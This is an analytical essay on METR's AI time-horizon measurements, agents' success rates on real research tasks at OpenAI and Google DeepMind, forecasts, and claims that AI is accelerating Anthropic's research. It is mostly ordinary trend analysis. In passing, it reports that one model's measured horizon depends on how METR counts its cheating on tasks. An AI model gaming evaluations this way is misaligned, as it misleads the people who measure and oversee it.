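### Did growth speed up in 2024?

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 is less than half its estimate for the period since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, concludes that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 110 days. The post connects the faster pace with reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results, and with the growing share of computing power that developers devote to it.

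Some acceleration is likely. If the time horizon had doubled every 196 days from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, it would have reached 114 minutes by the release of Opus 4.5. METR measured 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729. A constant doubling time of 196 days fits these measurements only if GPT-4's true horizon is near the top of its interval, which ends at 6.9 minutes, and Opus 4.5's is in the lower part of its interval. The new tasks can't fully explain the apparent acceleration, because the first suite already gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

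The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Analysts chose 2024 as a starting year after seeing the data, and even a noisy series with a constant trend will usually have some date after which it appears to rise faster. METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day estimate, and it depends heavily on the latest models, whose horizons are the hardest to measure.

The measured horizons alone can't show whether growth moved to a new steady pace, is still speeding up, or had a brief spurt. Kwa and colleagues found that, for models from early 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve on which growth keeps speeding up. But that comparison ended before most of the fast growth. With the Time Horizon 1.1 data, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four reasonable trend shapes fitted about equally well.

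Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty, which might seem to explain the change. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a small improvement could move a model's horizon through that range quickly. Leading models' horizons were in that range between March 2023, when GPT-4's was about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when Lee puts that of OpenAI's o1 at 40 minutes.

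But METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises evenly, so its horizons don't jump like this. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the horizons from a version of METR's method. So the faster rise on METR's chart probably reflects faster growth in ability on the suite, even if the labels in minutes are somewhat wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, which they describe as an empirical observation.

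Measures from outside METR also point to an acceleration, though perhaps a narrow one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI didn't find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test without outside tools, but Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so it might have missed a change.

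Progress may have accelerated again since late 2025. METR spent August to October 2026 reviewing internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but called that figure very uncertain.

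This is one company's index, not a time horizon. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, the best models across all developers may not show a similar acceleration.

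### What errors in human times do to the trend

METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times. An independent analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026), includes them. It accounts for failed human attempts, the small number of timings for many tasks, and tasks that no person completed, all of which METR's method ignores. AI wrote practically all of the code for the analysis, and the results are too recent for others to have checked them thoroughly.

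The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons themselves changed much more:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.
- Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because averages of successful attempts alone make hard tasks look too short.

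The doubling time hardly changes because an error that affects all horizons equally shifts the whole line without changing its slope. Even the range of corrections, from 28 to 47%, makes little difference. If the smaller correction applied to GPT-4 and the larger one to Opus 4.5, that would add only a fifth of a doubling to the 6.5 between them.

An error can change the slope only if it affects short and long tasks differently. ErnestScribbler describes one such bias that can't be tested with METR's public data. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easier tasks. Recent models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

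Random errors in the human times have the opposite effect. METR's rough correction for them lowers the best agents' 50% horizons by about 30%, or by as much as 60%. The next table applies these errors to the growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The factor of two for stronger people is an invented example.

| Assumed error | Doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 151 |
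| Every horizon is too low by a factor of 2.3 | 6.5 | 151 |
| Only Opus 4.5's horizon is too high, and should be 30% lower | 6.0 | 164 |
| Only Opus 4.5's horizon is too high, and should be 60% lower | 5.2 | 190 |
| Only Opus 4.5's horizon is too low by a factor of two | 7.5 | 131 |

Errors like these could therefore lengthen the estimated doubling time by more than a month or shorten it by three weeks. They can't account for all the growth, because the horizon rose about 90-fold between these two models. They would affect the estimate more over a shorter period, because the same error would be spread over fewer doublings.

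Kwa and colleagues encountered this problem when they calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified using the suite's own time estimates. They again found exponential growth, but with a shorter doubling time, which they attributed to those estimates. Two suites can thus give different doubling times for the same technology because of errors in estimating how long the easy tasks take.

### Cybersecurity and other kinds of work

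AISI also measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. In its 2025 trends report, it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete doubled about every eight months. It later shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. METR's figure also fell, from seven months to about four for recent models.

The agreement is encouraging because AISI is a separate organization with its own tasks. But the two series aren't fully independent. They measure overlapping groups of models from the same few developers, and both use technical tasks whose results a program can check. AISI's low token limit may also make the growth look slower, because it limits the newest models most.

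METR has also compared horizons in other domains and found similar exponential trends but very different levels, according to its tracking page. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an agent might handle hours of work in one field and only seconds or minutes in another. The doubling time for software tasks may be a fair guess for a different field, but the horizon for software tasks is not a fair guess for that field's horizon.

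A critical article in Transformer, a publication about AI, disputes that these comparisons support METR's main result. Many of the human completion times in the other domains are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are unlike real work, and the leading developers train their models hard for all of the benchmarks. If the same faults affect every series, the agreement between them is weak evidence. This objection is strongest against using the other benchmarks as proof that agents improve equally fast at ordinary work, but it is weaker against the claim that performance on checkable tasks has grown exponentially, since training for those tasks is one way to improve at them.

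The time horizon may not be a useful measure for some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak relationship between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it when the task involves understanding videos. Mertens and colleagues found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Time horizons are extremely sensitive to improvements in success rates when the time a task takes humans only weakly predicts whether an agent succeeds. If a new model doubles the odds of success on every task, its horizon becomes 3.3 times as long with the slope for Opus 4.5, which is about 0.4. In a domain where human time barely affects success and the slope is only 0.1, the same improvement makes the horizon about 120 times as long. The horizon would grow far more in the second domain even though the agent had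 improved equally in both. Readers therefore need to know how steeply success falls with task length in each field before comparing doubling times between them.

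## Comparing benchmark results with success on real work

METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks that a program can check. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published success rates for the work their own researchers give agents. For tasks of the same length, these rates are far below what the benchmarks suggest. Whether they are also rising more slowly depends on the level of success being measured.

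### OpenAI's success rates

In 2026, OpenAI published two reports on its researchers' use of agents, both with the main title *Research acceleration*. The first, published in September, covered January to July. The second, published in November, compared March with October. Agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

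Success varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's November report, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, measured from August to October. The other rows cover narrower kinds of task.

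| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, agents still failed about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks when working alone. The two claims are compatible because the system can ask for help and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a success rate.

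### How OpenAI classified tasks and results

In OpenAI's September report, an AI agent judged whether coding agents had succeeded at what researchers asked them to do. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The report's chart omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

OpenAI's task durations are estimates, and about a fifth of METR's estimates are off by more than a factor of four. OpenAI's two longer groups cover two to four hours and four to eight hours, so each spans only a factor of two. If OpenAI's estimates are no better than METR's, many tasks are in the wrong group, and the real difference in success between shorter and longer tasks is larger than reported.

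Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also change the rate. Suppose that 100 sessions include 40 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 30 that the classifier can't decide. The reported success rate is 57%, or 40 of the 70 decided sessions, but the true rate could be from 40% to 70%. The classifier may also accept work that later proves wrong. TechRadar notes that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

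The September and November rates measure different things, so joining them into one trend line would be a mistake. In September, a task could count as successful even if a researcher had stepped in to help, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. A 30% success rate by that measure would mean less than 15% without help. The November figures are for agents working on their own, and OpenAI had also updated its method in other ways. The rise from 23% to 46% avoids this problem because both numbers come from the November report.

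### The tasks change as the agents improve

A benchmark gives old and new agents the same tasks, while OpenAI's measurements cover whatever its researchers asked for each month. The company warns that the researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved.

Such a change could make progress look slower or faster than it was. Researchers who trust their agents more may hand over harder work, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length corrects for longer requests, but not for requests that are harder at the same length. The same report found notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the November report.

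Suppose researchers ask agents only for monitoring and for inference code (the 25% row in the table), and agents never get better at either. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of requests, overall success rises from 36% to 57%. Now suppose instead that agents' success rates on both tasks double to those in the table, while monitoring falls from 60% to 20% of requests. Overall success rises only from 29% to 36%. OpenAI could separate changes in agents' ability from changes in the mix of requests by saving a sample of real requests and running every new model on it.

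Each attempt probably used more agent time too. The median researcher used $1,500 worth of agent time a day in September and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The iXBT article reports that agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days for each day a researcher worked. Much of that increase comes from running several agents at once, but some of the rise in success may come from spending more on each task.

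### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

According to Naam's November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers a single period, so it shows a level of success but no trend.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used both companies' data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He compared the results with benchmark-based estimates, which he got by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons.

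| Company | 80% horizon on real work | Benchmark-based estimate is higher by a factor of | Implied benchmark-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 9 minutes | 41 | About 6 hours |
| OpenAI | 16 minutes, after adjustment | 33 | About 9 hours |

Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He doesn't say he adjusted the Google figure, so the table isn't evidence that OpenAI's agents are better than Google's.

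A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates for models since 2023, agents would need almost two years to close it, assuming success on real work grows at the same pace.

There is good reason to believe the gap is large. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite. An earlier METR review, in which software maintainers judged the work, also found a much shorter horizon. But the factors of 33 and 41 are less certain, for two reasons.

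First, the benchmark side of the comparison is an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon that Naam reads from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. With that figure, the gaps shrink to 15 for OpenAI and 27 for Google. These gaps are probably too small, since both companies now have newer models that would presumably score higher on METR's suite.

Second, METR and OpenAI may measure human time differently. METR's times are for skilled newcomers, who in one comparison took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimated how long its own experienced researchers would take, it would rate the same task as much shorter. Correcting for this would shrink the 33-fold gap to about 2- to 7-fold. OpenAI describes the duration only as the time "a human" would take, so it's unclear how much of this correction applies. Naam puts the difference at up to tenfold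 and argues that it is too small to explain the gaps.

### Is success on real work growing more slowly?

Naam's more important claim for forecasting is that the gap is widening. He argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predict. He also compares the horizon with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, and estimates that the scenario's original forecast is already more than 100 times too high.

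This seems to conflict with OpenAI's results on longer tasks, where success doubled in one group and rose 2.7-fold in the other within seven months. A rough calculation suggests that both can be true. Treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month:

| | March | October | Doublings | Months per doubling |
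|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1.4 | 5 |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 | 19 |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend since 2023, but the 80% horizon hardly grew. METR's trend would give 1.6 doublings in seven months. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 16.4 points a year. By Naam's rule of thumb, the 80% horizon doubles with every five points, so it would double 1.9 times in seven months, nearly five times as many doublings as in the table.

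Agents improved more on the longer group of tasks than on the shorter one between March and October, so the estimated curve of success rate against task length became shallower. It reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as about 15 minutes.

The estimates in the 80% row are sensitive to small changes in success rates because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate on the longer group had been 33% instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, nearly double March's. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is therefore partly luck. His estimate is more reliable for short tasks because OpenAI's charts include them.

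Requests that no agent could complete would lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible or fail because a tool is broken, an agent must complete 59% of the rest to reach 50% overall and 94% to reach 80%. If 20% of requests are like this, even an agent that completes all the rest reaches only 80%. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but it relies on an estimate of how common such requests are.

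OpenAI's data support Naam's claim that growth is slow at 80% success, but they don't support the broader claim that agents are improving slowly at real work. A company that needs tasks done correctly 80% of the time has gained less than the benchmarks suggest, while one that can work with a success rate near 50% on tasks that take several hours has gained a lot. Both conclusions are based on a few months of data from one company, whose researchers were changing what they asked for.

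### Objections to METR's tasks and sample

Before these data appeared, Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. He calls the tasks contrived and cites METR's own list of how they differ from real ones: programs score all of them, agents never have to work with or compete against other agents, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a heavy penalty for mistakes.

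Lee adds that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, the goal changes midway, or colleagues disagree about whether the work was good.

METR responded to the point about realism by rating its tasks for "messiness". Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* gives the example of a task that requires coordinating several streams of work in real time. Agents scored lower on messier tasks, but their scores improved at a similar pace to those on tidier ones. This is evidence that the trend isn't confined to the tidiest tasks. But even METR's messiest tasks had to be simple enough for a program to score, so they provide little evidence of how agents handle requests that are vague or whose results are hard to judge.

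Witkin also objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers to determine how long tasks take. METR replies that Kwa and colleagues deliberately timed skilled people without prior context rather than average workers. This explains who was in the sample but doesn't address the objection that it was too small.

In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that errors in human times affect the length of the horizons much more than how fast they grow. Witkin's objection is therefore a good reason not to take "12 hours" literally, but a weaker reason to doubt that the horizon has grown exponentially on METR's tasks.

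### Is a 50% success rate good enough?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, objects that an agent that succeeds half the time isn't reliable. Few employers would accept that error rate in work such as bookkeeping.

METR replies that it also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar pace. Witkin accepts this but points out that the tasks at 80% are much shorter. The 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same pace only if the slope of the success curve stays about the same, and the rough calculation from OpenAI's data suggests that the slope changed on real research work. METR's reply may therefore hold for its own tasks but not for the work Marcus has in mind.

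Agents that often fail can still be valuable. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These answers are hypothetical and come from people who work for a company that sells agents, so they may be too high. But researchers can inspect a result, discard it and try again, so an agent with a 46% success rate can still be very useful to them. That rate would be far too low for an agent that sends payments without anyone checking them.

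### Tests that require judgement

Kinniment and colleagues added tasks in METR's November 2026 update, including some that test judgement in AI research. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The results for evaluation design are harder to interpret. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements could be true if a model can clear the bar without designing a useful evaluation, but Newsroom America doesn't define the bar.

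Ratings like these rank the models but can't give a doubling time, because the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no measurable size to compare with the next step. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

Agents also did badly on a more realistic test of research judgement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars for AI use and computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

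The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or artificial data. Their own AI reviews found many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Still, neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day, and a test with a fixed goal and an automatic score might never have revealed this.

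Interviews at OpenAI produced similar findings. Safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed certain solutions with agents, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas.

### When an agent becomes more expensive than a person

METR proposed another measure in July 2026, the *expenditure horizon*. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that it compares how much an agent and a person have to spend to achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to make easy improvements cheaply and then get stuck. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two cost the same, and above which the person becomes better value than the agent.

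METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, 82 improvements had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

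Suppose an agent achieves a 0.8% gain after spending $1,000, a 1.2% gain after $3,000, and little more with further spending. A person would need $2,000 to achieve the 0.8% gain and $3,000, the same as the agent, to achieve the 1.2% gain, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000.

Six models worked on the speedrun separately, starting from a highly optimized version from March 2026. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 for computing and the model's own costs. The models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, both savings of less than two seconds.

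The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, although many weren't very original. He praised one low-level optimization by GPT-5.5 as clever.

The highest result is better than it may sound. At METR's hourly rate, $3,300 pays for about 22 hours of skilled work on a speedrun that volunteers had already been improving for almost two years. But the speedrun has a clear goal and an automatic score, so its results are easier to check than those of most research.

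The estimate also depends heavily on the cost of human work, which METR calls very uncertain. If people needed only $1,250 for each 1% gain, the horizon in the example above would fall from $3,000 to $1,000 even though the agent hadn't changed. The contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work, which makes the cost of an improvement hard to reconstruct.

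## Projecting the trend forward

To project a time horizon, a forecaster needs a starting horizon *h*₀, a doubling time *D* and a number of months *t*:

*h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

The table starts from a time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, METR's minimum for Claude Mythos Preview, and runs 20 months, to December 2027. The doubling times are 7 months, from METR's original paper; 4.3 months, from its later estimate for models since 2023; and 3.6 months, which corresponds to the tenfold yearly growth in *METR Time Horizons*.

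| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | 50% horizon in December 2027 | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 116 hours | 3 |
| 4.3 months | 4.7 | 400 hours | 10 |
| 3.6 months | 5.6 | 750 hours | 19 |

The starting horizon is also uncertain. Projecting METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) and the ends of its interval (5.3 and 66 hours) from February 2026 to the same December, 22 months ahead, gives:

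| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 47 hours | 180 hours | 370 hours |
| 12 hours | 110 hours | 420 hours | 830 hours |
| 66 hours | 580 hours | 2,300 hours | 4,600 hours |

The projected horizons range from about a week of full-time work to more than two years. Over this projection period, the starting horizon matters more than the doubling time, because the ends of its interval differ by a factor of 12, while the choice of doubling time changes the result by a factor of 8. In projections longer than about 27 months, the doubling time matters more.

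A forecaster can also estimate when the horizon will reach a given length. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings. The horizon would reach that length in May 2030 if it doubles every seven months, in October 2028 if it doubles every 4.3 months, and in May 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months. These dates are for a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's.

### Curves that agree about the past

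The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Growth is *super-exponential* if each doubling takes less time than the last, and slower than exponential if each takes more. The next table assumes a doubling time of 4.3 months in April 2026 and changes the length of each successive doubling by 10%.

| Each doubling takes | March 2025 | April 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
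| 10% longer than the last | 1.2 hours | 16 hours | 260 hours | 900 hours |
| As long as the last | 2.0 hours | 16 hours | 400 hours | 2,800 hours |
| 10% less time than the last | 2.8 hours | 16 hours | 980 hours | 126,000 hours |

In March 2025, the highest and lowest curves differ by a factor of 2.4. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4, released two months later, is wider than that gap, covering a factor of 2.9. Measurements from many models help somewhat in choosing between the curves, but four trend shapes still fitted METR's January 2026 data about equally well. By December 2028, the highest curve is about 140 times the lowest.

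A curve that levels off is even harder to recognize early. Suppose the horizon follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours. At 16 hours, it would still be growing at 98% of the exponential rate, so nobody could have detected the ceiling in the spring of 2026. By December 2027, the horizon would reach about 290 hours instead of 400.

Epoch AI compared seven trend shapes in its study of acceleration. Two allow a single change of pace, for example when reasoning models appeared, and four allow growth to keep accelerating. A faster pace since 2024 is compatible with both kinds, but they give very different forecasts. After a single change, the new doubling time stays constant, while under continuing acceleration any measured doubling time is soon out of date.

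The super-exponential curve in the table becomes infinite after 43 months, in November 2029. An infinite 50% horizon would mean that agents succeed at least half the time no matter how long the task is. Cotra gives a reason why something like this might happen. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to split among several people, but a project of several months usually consists of smaller pieces that different people can do. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour pieces and also divide up the work, they could make progress on projects of any size.

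Cotra doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. A colleague of hers suggests measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which is about the same as one person's time for short tasks but can be much shorter for long ones. A steady improvement on the team scale would therefore look super-exponential on METR's scale.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

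On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. At the time, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at just under five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. Continuing that trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she predicted a higher figure because growth might have sped up.

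By February, Opus 4.6 had reached half of Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year. At least once, it solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software engineering tasks, which are all estimated to take people more than eight hours. Cotra then raised her guess to over 100 hours.

Most of her original error came from the doubling time she chose. Starting from Opus 4.5 and doubling every 4.3 months gives 39 hours by December 2026, close to her 80th percentile. Her revised guess may be too high. Starting from 16 hours in April, the three doubling times give 35, 58 and 75 hours by December, and reaching 100 hours would require doubling every three months.

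METR's later results are inconclusive because Mythos Preview's figure is only a minimum and GPT-5.6 Sol's depends on how METR counts cheating. The longer tasks METR added in November are better suited to testing a forecast of 24 or 100 hours.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best model's 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR's figure for Mythos Preview on 8 May was already 3 hours 6 minutes, and Naam read the same chart as about 4 hours. If the horizon doubled every 4.3 months from METR's figure, it would pass 3.4 hours in under three weeks and reach about 11 hours by December. Even if it doubled only every seven months, it would reach almost 7 hours by then.

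Both forecasts were too low, but forecasters don't always underestimate agents. Cotra's predictions of benchmark scores for 2025 had been somewhat too high, and Naam estimates that the original *AI 2027* forecast was far too high.

### Projecting through the Capabilities Index

Few tasks are long enough to test the best agents, so some forecasters project the Epoch Capabilities Index instead. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can score a model tested on only some of the benchmarks. It can also add new, harder benchmarks to replace those on which the best models already score near the maximum.

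The forecaster then converts points into task length, using the rule that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. A rise of 15 points a year therefore means a doubling every four months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes in April 2026 to about 100 hours by December 2027.

Small errors in the rule have large effects. If a doubling takes six points instead of five, the result is 56 hours, and if it takes four, 240 hours. Forecasters can estimate the rule only from models with both an index score and a well-measured horizon, and so far those models have 80% horizons of a few hours at most. Five more points won't double the horizon again if the longer tasks require a skill that the index hardly tests, such as keeping a project consistent for several weeks.

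The benchmarks behind the index are also nearing saturation, so the top scores depend on fewer questions and on assumptions about their difficulty. Developers can train for the benchmarks too. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimizes more for its own set of benchmarks than for Epoch AI's. If so, a rule fitted to one index may give the wrong horizon when applied to the other.

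### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The main evidence for an upward bend is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and the use of AI. One of them had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

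The central public figure is the 1.9-fold acceleration of Anthropic's own index. METR's chart, reproduced in the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), shows the index's growth rising from about 15 points a year to about 29. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

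METR's figure of 1.9 depends on several choices. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

Toby Ord proposed another reading of the same scores, which Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours describes. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of its reasoning that Anthropic didn't redact. He may be right, but outsiders can't check, and 1.4 is about as defensible as 1.9 on the public evidence alone.

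METR's guess that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI is even weaker. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but its evidence is also redacted. It thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and doesn't yet make the most important contributions on its own. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considers these estimates very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual work isn't the same as speeding up the whole company.

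Kwa (2026), a note by METR's Thomas Kwa, addresses the question using the amount of code produced. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that, if the code is of similar quality and no wordier, coding agents at least double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Even if each researcher's output doubled, the pace of progress would not necessarily double, because researchers also have to wait for experiments and compete for computing power.

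Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. In his statement, published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic later said in a stock market filing that it had crossed its own warning threshold, at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The filing shows that the company accepts a speedup factor near two, but it isn't independent confirmation.

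The projection depends heavily on which speedup factor is used. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours in April 2026 with a doubling time of 4.3 months, and its growth then speeds up by the same factor as the index. In December 2027, the horizon would be about 1,100 hours with a factor of 1.3, 7,300 hours with 1.9, and 250,000 hours with 3. These results are too far apart to guide a decision, and no task suite could test the higher ones.

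### What could slow the trend

Developers can increase the computing power for reinforcement learning by buying more of it or by moving it from other kinds of training, but the second source runs out. If total training compute grows fourfold a year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 2% to 50% in two years, compute for reinforcement learning grows 400-fold. In the next two years it can grow at most 32-fold, because the share can only double, to 100%. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts slower growth for this reason, starting in 2026 or 2027.

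Spending is a broader limit. If Imas and Garicano are right about its role in the recent acceleration, the pace will last only as long as spending and other inputs keep growing as fast. Under the simple assumption that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of inputs, halving the growth rate of inputs would lengthen the doubling time from 4.3 to 8.6 months. The horizon in December 2027 would then be about 80 hours instead of 400.

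METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this explanation, because inputs also include researchers, data and computing power for experiments. METR also examined hiring and data and, according to Rodriguez, concluded that such factors may have started Anthropic's acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

Revenue is one way to judge whether spending can keep growing. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026. Part of that growth came from taking customers from competitors, which can't continue once Anthropic has most of the market. He therefore watches whether Anthropic stays near its longer-term rate of tenfold a year or falls back to OpenAI's slower one.

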